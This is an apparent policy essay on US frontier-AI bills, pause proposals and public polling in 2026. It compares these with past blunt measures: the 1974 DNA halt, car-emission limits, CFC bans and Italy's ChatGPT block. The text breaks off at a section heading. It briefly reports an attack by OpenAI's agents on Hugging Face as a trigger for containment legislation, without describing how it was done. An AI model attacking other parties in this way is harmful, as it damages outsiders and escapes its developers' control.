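Congress came under pressure to act on AI after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, with new language on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

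In the second week of September, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, warning that AI threatened humanity. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman agreed with him the same day and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that required testing and let the government block unsafe models.

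None of them was asking for a pause. Altman said progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could be, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). In the same report, Mark Zuckerberg pushed back against even a coordinated slowdown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists other obstacles, including the race with China and the profits at stake.

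Republican leaders rejected the idea almost at once. On 13 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation. The next day, Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 15 September, Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves and "we cannot have a moratorium" because the United States would lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

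Most of the bills before Congress were much less restrictive than a moratorium. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted frontier models to have a "kill switch", and Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce his own kill switch bill. Senators expected none of these bills to advance soon, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

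John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the most powerful senators involved, were still negotiating a draft bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in court. But the draft would also override state laws, and the negotiators disagreed over who should test the models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Thune was unsure whether the bill would gain any traction.

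Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the midterm elections.

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September, while Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. Besides the ban and the pause, it would require companies to submit plans to a new federal department before developing a model and to get approval before releasing it. Roll Call reported that Casar had already faced objections, some from the technology industry, to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement.

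Congress therefore passed neither the mild bills nor the blunt one, and pause supporters can fairly point out that asking for less got nothing enacted that month. But the milder bills had got further. Several had sponsors from both parties, and some had passed a committee, while the proposal to ban superintelligence came from two of the most left-wing members of Congress.

Trump's position softened during the autumn. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes government approval before release as the administration's current practice. The president had therefore begun to do some of what Congress had failed to require, but a later president could end these measures as easily as Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

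### The bills on the table in December

Three competing bills on frontier AI in early December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
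| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block a dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards | A licence before release | Binding standards, and power to block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Limits on the pace of progress | None | None | The regulator may set them |

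In September, Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). His bill followed less than three months later.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test a model before its release and also before the developer used it in-house, which matters if the main danger is that the model will help build its successor. Developers would also be liable if their models harmed outsiders without being instructed to.

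The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities, or how much computing power and other resources went into developing them. It could require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. If it set the permitted growth close to zero, it would impose something very like a pause without any member of Congress having voted for one. This bill blurs the line between step-by-step regulation and a halt more than the other two do.

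Its main weakness is that, although emergency orders to stop would be available almost immediately, most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. By then, at the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, reaching a given level of ability would take about a fifteenth as much compute.

The sponsors published the bill as a discussion draft, so it may change a good deal. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, stresses clear rules and room for states such as Utah to set their own safeguards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, so it has lost its main Republican supporter since July.

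On 7 December Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, went much further than these bills. In an interview with TIME, she called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centres and selling powerful chips to China. She also proposed a joint congressional committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946 (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*).

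Slotkin is a moderate from a state that Trump won in 2024, and TIME calls her a rising star in her party. Leicht had expected support for a pause to come from the left and right edges of Congress. Slotkin is only one senator, but her support makes it harder to dismiss a pause as a fringe demand.

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any bill will still usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and it will then need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of each house. A pause would therefore need many Republican votes or a president who had changed his mind. The SAFE AI Act would too, but it already has a Republican sponsor and less demanding requirements.

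### What people tell pollsters

American adults say they want AI regulated, and many say they would support stronger measures. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 91 percent wanted safety guardrails for AI. YouGov asked about a pause in 2023, soon after the open letter calling for one, and Gallup asked in 2025 whether people would keep safety rules even if that slowed progress. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, commissioned a survey on that subject later that year.

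| When | Sample | What the question proposed | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 US adults (YouGov) | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% |
| April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults (Gallup) | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults (Future of Life Institute) | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or no superhuman AI ever | 64% |
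| Reported in December 2026 | US adults (Quinnipiac) | Safety guardrails for AI systems | 91% |

Support seems to fall as the proposal gets blunter, from about nine in ten for guardrails to about two in three for a pause or a conditional ban. But the polls come from different years and asked different questions, so bluntness may not explain the whole gap. A good test would split one sample randomly into thirds and ask each third about "guardrails", a "pause" or a "ban".

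Small changes in a poll question's wording can greatly affect measured support. YouGov told people that more than a thousand technology leaders had called for a pause, and 69 percent supported one. The survey researchers who replied to Clare estimated support at 51 percent in the same year. Almost nobody opposes "guardrails", because the word doesn't suggest a drawback. It can mean limits that companies choose for themselves, which Johnson could accept, or a complete halt to development, which Sanders could accept.

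The Future of Life Institute's figure combines people who want to wait for proof of safety with people who never want superhuman AI, so it doesn't measure support for a permanent ban. More recently, a poll for the newsletter Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown (Hashim et al.).

Even at its lowest support in these surveys, a pause had twice as many supporters as opponents. Public opinion alone therefore can't explain why legislatures have adopted disclosure laws and not a pause, or why Congress has yet to pass even the guardrails that nine in ten people say they want. A likely reason is that few voters choose a candidate because of AI, which is also why da Rui and Fournes wanted a mass movement. Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major issue in the 2026 midterm campaigns, which suggests that this may be changing.

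### Do demands for a pause help milder bills?

The radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's extremists on its moderates. Extremists may help the moderates, as some observers think Extinction Rebellion did in Britain, or they may let opponents treat everyone who wants a testing law as secretly wanting a ban.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), with two online experiments and 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical group in the same movement. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but a radical agenda did not. Demanding a pause is an agenda, so the study gives little reason to expect it to help moderate groups. The participants were also ordinary people judging activists, and legislators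 bargaining over a bill may respond differently.

Events in Congress since September can support either view. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that warnings of doom had "breathed new life" into older bipartisan bills, such as the kill-switch bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for pushing Congress to act, but that a "more measured approach" was needed. This is consistent with a helpful radical flank, in which a moderate uses the ban to present his own position as the sensible one.

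Representative George Whitesides did something similar in December when he helped to found a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety. He said that Washington too often treated the issue as a choice between doing nothing and banning AI, which he called a "false choice". It is hard to tell whether the ban helped him. It gave him a position to contrast with his own, but he evidently thought that talk of a ban was getting in the way.

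Johnson's remarks in September are the best evidence of harm. He answered calls for a slower pace by rejecting a moratorium, which is easier to attack than a testing law. But he also said companies could regulate themselves, so he would probably have resisted the milder bills anyway.

The main bills became stronger between June and December. The June draft included disclosure and audits but would have overridden state laws for three years. By December, all three bills included a power to block models and left stronger state laws in place. The Sanders–Casar bill probably doesn't deserve much credit for this, because the FRONTIER Act already had an emergency power in July, and Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block models before Sanders and Casar introduced their text.

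The sponsors give other reasons. Trahan cited the abilities of a new model, Subramanyam responded to the attack on Hugging Face, and Beyer spoke of recent incidents and warnings from experts. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, he and his colleagues wrote their bill to monitor self-improving AI in response to the AI employees' July statement, which did not ask for a halt. Politicians have little reason to credit a more radical rival, so their accounts don't rule out some influence. But the evidence covers only a few months of one Congress, with an election in the middle, so nobody can separate the effect of the ban from that of other events.

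A mild bill can also make a stricter one harder to pass. Brennan and colleagues recall that when campaigners wanted to ban police use of facial recognition in 2019, several technology companies began to support regulation instead. Washington state then passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that made audits optional and left police free to use the technology. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) feared that passing a draft federal bill from Anthropic would forestall stronger regulation. Anthropic had circulated the draft among lawmakers in October, and Hashim thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

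So far, the state AI laws have not had that effect. California's SB 53 left out audits, but Illinois required them less than a year after Newsom signed it. On 8 December 2026, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* reported that California lawmakers wanted independent auditors stationed inside the leading companies, which would go further than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. In these states, stronger proposals have followed a weak first law, though neither has yet given itself the power to stop a model.

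## Episodes where a single decisive rule moved governments

Congress has debated frontier AI for years without passing a binding law on it, but this is weak evidence that it won't pass one soon. Political scientists who follow policies over decades find that most barely change for years and then change a great deal in a short time.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) trace it to limited attention. A government faces thousands of issues, so it leaves nearly all of them to small groups of specialists, such as those in an agency, a legislative subcommittee and the affected industry. These groups bargain and make small adjustments, much as Lindblom described. Congress and the president can consider only a few issues at a time. When an issue reaches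 them, politicians and campaigners who had never dealt with it join in, and most of these newcomers want change.

An issue often gets that far because people have started to see it differently. A small group of insiders ran American nuclear policy while the public associated reactors with progress and expertise, but began to lose control when opponents associated reactors with danger. Crime policy changed quickly in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

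### What budget records show

The main statistical evidence comes from budgets. Baumgartner and colleagues calculated the yearly inflation-adjusted changes in 60 categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2003. There were far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge ones than in the bell curve that would have resulted if officials had adjusted spending smoothly to new circumstances. Some categories grew by more than 160 percent in a single year.

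Researchers have found the same shape in the budgets of American states, Texas school districts and several European countries. In *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, Epp and Baumgartner checked whether quirks in the federal data could have produced it, and found that removing them made only small differences. The theory that budgets change in small steps was therefore right about most years, but it did not address the years of large change.

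Laws and budgets also change in bigger jumps than measures of attention such as hearings, newspaper coverage and bill introductions. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this to friction. A bill in Congress has to get past committees, both chambers and the president, so pressure builds until it can overcome all of them, and then policy changes a lot at once. By this reasoning, a Congress that has held many hearings on AI and passed nothing could be close to a large change. It could also do nothing, because legislators often weaken or drop a reform after it has reached the agenda.

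### Disasters as triggers

Many people expect a disaster to push governments to act. In political science, a "focusing event" is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws the attention of the public and officials at the same time. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is arguably one. Thomas Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that such events lead interest groups to mobilise, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. The outcome depends on the kind of event and on who is already organised in the field.

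Most of the evidence that disasters bring reform comes from studies of one or a few disasters. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) looked at 85 countries instead. Each government had scored its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk. The paper compared the change in these scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number and severity of floods, storms and other disasters in the earlier period, relative to each country's own past.

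The relationship between disasters and the scores governments gave themselves was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Chile and Japan are both rich, and both had suffered far more deaths from disasters than usual, yet Chile's average score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's barely changed. Governments may grade themselves generously, and storms, unlike industrial accidents, are not man-made. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an AI disaster would automatically produce good AI law.

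Other crises can have the opposite effect. *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* (Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues, 2019) found that economic crises made social, environmental and morality policy change more incrementally.

Punctuated equilibrium theory does not predict when policy will shift or in which direction. Baumgartner and colleagues write that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". Sewerin, Cashore and Howlett (2022), in *New pathways to major policy change*, point out that the best-known theories have focused more on change itself than on where it leads. A burst of attention to AI could produce a halt to training or a revival of the failed bar on state AI laws.

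The theory also leaves open what a blunt measure can achieve once attention arrives. Four questions help in comparing past cases:

- **Who could impose the rule?** If one body can act alone, nobody has to assemble a majority.
- **Who lost by it?** A few large losers will fight harder than many small ones.
- **Was a substitute at hand?** People give up a product more easily if they can switch to another.
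- **What did the government do next?** It might build on the rule, weaken it or forget it.

### The 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments

Around 1970, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the tumour genes could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium used in laboratories everywhere and also found in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off on putting the new DNA into bacteria.

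By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put genes for resistance to an antibiotic into *E. coli*, and the bacteria had copied and used them. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the academy passed the request to Berg. In April 1974 he met a small group at MIT, and they drafted an open letter that *Science* published on 26 July.

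According to Time's *Doomsday*, the signatories asked for a halt only to experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. They also asked for an international conference and for a federal committee to draw up safety rules. They had no power to enforce the halt, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that scientists universally observed it, although many protested.

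It helped that the field was tiny and that Berg, Cohen and Boyer all signed, so the people who asked for the halt were the ones who would have to stop. Only a few laboratories lost out, and they could do other experiments while they waited. They also didn't have to give up the technique's commercial promise. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the halt.

The halt also had a natural end. About 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter. Most of the scientists agreed to resume under strict safeguards. In July 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funded most of this research, issued guidelines based on their recommendations.

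The guidelines matched precautions to danger in two ways. Laboratories had four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good practice at P1 to airlocks, protective clothing and showers at P4. Three levels of biological protection relied on bacteria that would struggle to live outside the laboratory. At the middle level, researchers had to use a strain so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive there. Research could go on because scientists could use these weakened strains instead of ordinary ones, though they had not yet developed them when they met at Asilomar.

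The federal government replaced a blunt halt with detailed rules in just under two years. It didn't need a new law, because the NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the guidelines. Members of Congress proposed several bills in the 1970s, but none passed. Some local politicians went further. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976, and lifted the halt early the next year after a panel of residents recommended extra safeguards.

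Compliance was good but not perfect. In March 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco learned that they had accidentally broken the guidelines by cloning a rat insulin gene with a carrier that the NIH had approved only provisionally. By then the technique was also moving into industry, where the NIH could not threaten to withdraw grants. Boyer had co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in 1976.

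The link between the halt and the guidelines is unusually clear, since the signatories had asked for the committee that wrote them. Historians disagree about whether the result was a success. Berg later credited the scientists' early caution with helping the field advance safely. Critics, including the historian Susan Wright, argue that the scientists focused on laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and commercial use, and that their self-regulation helped keep Congress from intervening. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, after experience suggested that the experiments were much less dangerous than feared.

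The 1974 halt ended easily partly because the danger turned out to be small, which limits the comparison with AI. We can infer little from it about how the same scientists would have behaved if early experiments had confirmed their fears while a billion-dollar industry was waiting.

### The 90 percent cut in car emissions

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set emissions targets that no carmaker could yet meet. By the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models. By the 1976 model year, they had to emit 90 percent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models. Senators based these figures on estimates of what healthy air required rather than on what engineers said they could build. Lawyers and economists call this technology-forcing regulation. *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations*, by Miller and Solomon, describes how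 California pioneered it in the 1960s.

Congress could impose the rule by itself, and in a rare moment of agreement, the Senate approved the bill unanimously (Manheim, 2020, *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*). President Nixon signed it on 31 December 1970. The law went against some of the most powerful companies in the country. The penalty for selling a car that failed the standard was up to $10,000, more than twice the price of a typical new car, so the law in effect threatened to ban the sale of new cars.

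That threat was so large that carmakers could hope nobody would carry it out. In 1972 a General Motors vice president told Congress that having to fit catalytic converters to all its 1975 models could conceivably cause "complete stoppage of the entire production", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*. Catalytic converters use metals such as platinum to turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases.

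Congress had included one safety valve. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone the deadlines by a year if the technology was not available. The postponements then went much further:

1. **May 1972:** The EPA refused the carmakers' request for an extra year.
2. **February 1973:** A federal appeals court told the agency to reconsider. The judges thought that wrongly refusing a delay could do enormous economic damage, while wrongly granting one would do limited harm to the air.
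3. **April 1973:** The EPA granted the year for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons but set weaker interim limits for 1975, with stricter ones in California. It later granted a year for nitrogen oxides too.
4. **June 1974:** Congress, worried about energy after the Arab oil embargo, postponed the deadlines again.
5. **March 1975:** The EPA gave another year, partly because it feared that converters would emit sulphuric acid.
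6. **August 1977:** Congress rewrote the timetable just as carmakers were about to build 1978 models that would have broken the law.

| Pollutant | Original deadline for the 90 percent cut | When the full limit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 models | 1980 models |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 models | 1981 models, with waivers for some until 1983 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 models | Phased in from 1994 models, after a weaker limit in 1981 |

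The government missed every date it had set, one by almost two decades. But carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most of their 1975 models to meet the interim limits, and production did not stop. Lead in petrol ruins converters, so the EPA also required oil companies to supply unleaded fuel. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the start of the long reduction of lead in American petrol to these rules, in 1974. Few people in 1970 had expected a limit on exhaust gases to help remove lead from petrol.

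Accounts differ on how much the Clean Air Act was responsible for the catalytic converter. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) calls the Act probably the most famous technology-forcing law in American history and says no existing technology could meet its standards. But Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* notes that Eugène Houdry had invented a rudimentary converter by the late 1950s. The federal government accused the carmakers of conspiring for years to keep pollution controls off the market, and they settled in 1969.

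The two accounts are compatible if the law forced companies to develop an idea they had been neglecting. Some engineers welcomed the pressure. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars, so the government had to shape the market. The law also left companies free to choose their method. Johnson describes how carmakers began to rethink combustion, and Honda built an engine that could meet the 1975 limits without a converter.

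The law's costs and benefits are harder to measure. Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues reviewed decades of research on the Clean Air Act and found that nobody had yet rigorously evaluated its specific technology requirements. California's separate rules, oil prices and foreign competition all affected car design in the same years, so no simple comparison can isolate the effect of the 90 percent target.

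Delaying a deadline would undermine an AI pause more than it undermined car emissions rules. The United States still got much cleaner cars after its deadline slipped by five years, because engineers kept working on them in the meantime. If Congress set a date for halting AI training and then postponed it by five years, companies would spend those years building what the halt was meant to prevent.

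### CFCs, from spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic gases that companies once used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and cleaning fluids. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Laboratory chemistry supported their theory, but nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

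Spray cans were the first target because they accounted for roughly half of American CFC use and most people could manage without them. Many consumers switched to alternatives before the government required it. In June 1975 the manufacturer Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and Oregon passed the first state ban. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory that CFCs deplete ozone in September 1976, and federal agencies announced the next month that they would phase out unnecessary uses.

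Three agencies shared responsibility for the CFC aerosol ban. The EPA used the new Toxic Substances Control Act, the Food and Drug Administration covered drugs and cosmetics, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission covered other household products. They published final rules in March 1978. Companies had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols by 15 October and stop filling cans with them by 15 December. Asthma inhalers and a few other essential products were exempt.

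Companies could comply with existing technology, either by using propane or butane as a propellant, which cost less than CFCs, or by selling pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. DuPont and other CFC makers lost a large market but kept their sales for refrigeration, air conditioning, foam and cleaning, where substitutes were much worse or did not exist.

Those other uses show how much having a substitute mattered. The United States banned most CFC aerosols four years after the first warning, but rich countries did not stop making CFCs for nearly all other purposes until 1996, 22 years after that warning. The chemistry and several of the companies were the same in both cases. Substitutes may not explain the whole difference, because spray cans were also more visible and easier to see as frivolous.

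The American government made little further progress for several years. In 1980 the EPA proposed to limit total CFC production, but the Reagan administration let the idea drop. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes around the same time. The ban may have contributed to the delay, since many Americans thought that giving up spray cans had solved the problem. Growth in other uses and other countries cancelled out the reduction, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

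The ban also shaped the US position in international negotiations, where each side proposed the kind of control it had already adopted. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had restricted aerosols and proposed that other countries do the same. The European Community had instead capped its production capacity, at a level well above what its companies were producing, and wanted other countries to adopt a cap. In March 1985 the two sides signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research but set no limits on CFCs.

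Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had thinned dramatically each spring. American producers endorsed some international limits in September 1986 because they feared stricter rules at home that would not bind their foreign competitors. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the century. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990, agreeing to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996.

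Scholars still argue about why the treaty succeeded:

- **The ozone hole.** It frightened the public, but scientists did not yet know that CFCs caused it. Decisive measurements came in from aircraft only around the time of the signing, and the negotiators had agreed not to rely on the hole.
- **Scientific assessments.** Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to an authoritative international assessment of the science in 1986, which limited the room for dispute.
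- **National self-interest.** Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), points out that the United States expected to gain far more from preventing skin cancer than it would pay, even if it acted alone.
- **The earlier ban.** American companies had already borne the cost of restrictions at home, so they had reason to want the same burden placed on foreign firms.

The ban probably helped by showing that a restriction was bearable and by giving American industry a reason to want a treaty. It cannot have been enough on its own, because the treaty came nine years later and governments did very little for much of that time.

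The European cap was a blunt rule, easy to state and check, but it restrained almost nobody. A compute threshold set above every company's plans would have the same defect.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The quickest of the four episodes involves AI itself. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order took effect immediately, before any full investigation.

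The Garante used an existing privacy law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on people's data, did not tell them about it, sometimes produced false information about them, and did not check users' ages, according to DataGuidance (2023). OpenAI had 20 days to respond. The European Audiovisual Observatory records that OpenAI itself blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate.

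OpenAI and the regulator met on 5 April. OpenAI then wrote on 6 and 7 April to ask the regulator to lift the limit, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). That decision gave OpenAI until 30 April to carry out most of the required measures and until 15 May to run an information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) adds that the company had to plan a system to keep out children under 13, and teenagers without their parents' consent.

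ChatGPT returned in Italy on 28 April, after four weeks offline there. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) reports that OpenAI had by then published a page telling both users and non-users what personal data it used for training. People could fill in a form to object to the use of their data, and users could keep their conversations out of training, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

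Here the substitute was a changed version of the same product. OpenAI had to add notices, settings and age checks, but it did not have to retrain its models or remove Italians' data from them. The additions cost little compared with losing a national market, and other European regulators might soon have demanded them too. Brasseur (2023) reported that authorities in France, Spain, Germany and other countries were considering similar action.

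Italian users lost more than OpenAI did in the short run, but many bypassed the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block, then recovered. More people in Italy also used tools that hide a user's location.

The block may not have caused every change. OpenAI offered the training setting to users everywhere and may already have been planning it. But the company made the changes within weeks of an order that listed them, and asked for the order to be lifted in return, so the block at least determined when they arrived in Italy.

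The slower, more careful part of the case achieved much less. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced in December, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month media campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first GDPR fine involving generative AI. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, the alleged violations included a failure to carry out the campaign ordered in 2023. The Garante had given up its strongest means of pressure by lifting the block before that campaign was due.

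A court in Rome suspended Italy's fine against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court considered only one of OpenAI's ten objections. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the judge decided Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, and did not find the company innocent. European law generally gives the lead role to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base. OpenAI had no such base when the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, blocked ChatGPT, but it later set one up in Ireland.

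So a crude order brought changes in four weeks, while a reasoned decision took 19 months to issue and lost in court 16 months later. Supporters of blunt measures can fairly cite this. But the changes were modest, affecting how OpenAI dealt with Italian users and not the training of more capable models. Now that OpenAI has a European base, another national regulator would need to use emergency powers to do the same.

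### How far the episodes can be compared

The four questions bring out some similarities:

| Episode | Who could impose the rule | Who lost by it | Substitute | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | The scientists, then their main funder | A few laboratories, briefly | Other experiments, then weakened bacteria | Wrote detailed guidelines and relaxed them |
| Car emissions | Congress | Large carmakers and makers of leaded fuel | A crude converter that needed development | Postponed the deadlines but kept the limits |
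| CFC aerosols | Three federal agencies | CFC makers | Cheaper propellants, ready to use | Stalled, then negotiated a treaty |
| ChatGPT in Italy | One regulator | OpenAI and its Italian users | The same product with new notices and settings | Lifted the block, then lost in court |

Each rule was narrower than its reputation suggests. The scientists stopped only some experiments, Congress regulated only new cars, the CFC ban exempted refrigerators, and the Italian order applied only in Italy. The people affected could continue most of what they were doing. A halt to all frontier training would be harder on the leading companies, whose investors are paying for better models.

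The carmakers were as powerful in their day as AI companies are now, but they could not prevent the 1970 law. Their influence showed afterwards, in courts and committees, when fewer voters were watching. Only the 1970 episode needed a legislative vote to begin. In the other three, an agency or a group of scientists could act on their own, which suggests that existing powers may matter more than public enthusiasm in getting a blunt measure started.

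But four cases are too few to tell whether the substitute, the weakness of the losers or the ease of imposing the rule made the difference. Even if each of the first three questions had only two possible answers, there would be eight combinations, and four episodes could cover at most half of them.

Memory also distorts the choice of cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments adopted 100 blunt rules and 10 led to lasting reform. If historians remembered 8 of those successes and only 9 of the 90 failures, almost half of the remembered rules would be successes, although the true rate was one in ten. Something similar may have happened in research on disasters, where memorable cases suggested that reform follows a catastrophe, but a study of 85 countries found no such tendency. A fair count would include the halts that collapsed or never ended, along with the many proposals that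 no government adopted.

AI companies also differ from the groups these rules governed. Biologists in 1974 depended on federal grants, carmakers needed large factories that inspectors could visit, and CFC makers could sell the replacement chemicals. AI companies raise their own money, and their models are easy to copy. No government in the four episodes feared that stopping would give another country a decisive military advantage.

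## Episodes where blunt measures were weakened, overturned or made permanent

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett sorts moratoria on technologies into two groups. Some end quickly, like the 1974 halt to certain DNA experiments, and others harden into indefinite bans, like those on human cloning. But some of the best-known moratoria took a less direct route:

| Measure | Who imposed it, and how | Planned ending | What happened |
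|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Three governments, by public statements | After a year, or with a treaty | The Soviet Union resumed tests in 1961; a partial treaty followed in 1963 |
| Whaling moratorium, 1982 | An international commission, by amending treaty rules | New catch limits, after a review due by 1990 | Still in force |
| Deepwater drilling moratorium, 2010 | The US interior secretary, by an order under an offshore leasing law | After six months | A court blocked it after 25 days; officials reissued it, then lifted it seven weeks early |
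| German nuclear moratorium, 2011 | The federal government, through orders from state ministries | After three months | Parliament closed the reactors for good |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | The White House, by withholding research grants | A new policy on such research | A review process in 2017, then a new pause in 2025 |

### Nuclear tests: a promise with no inspectors

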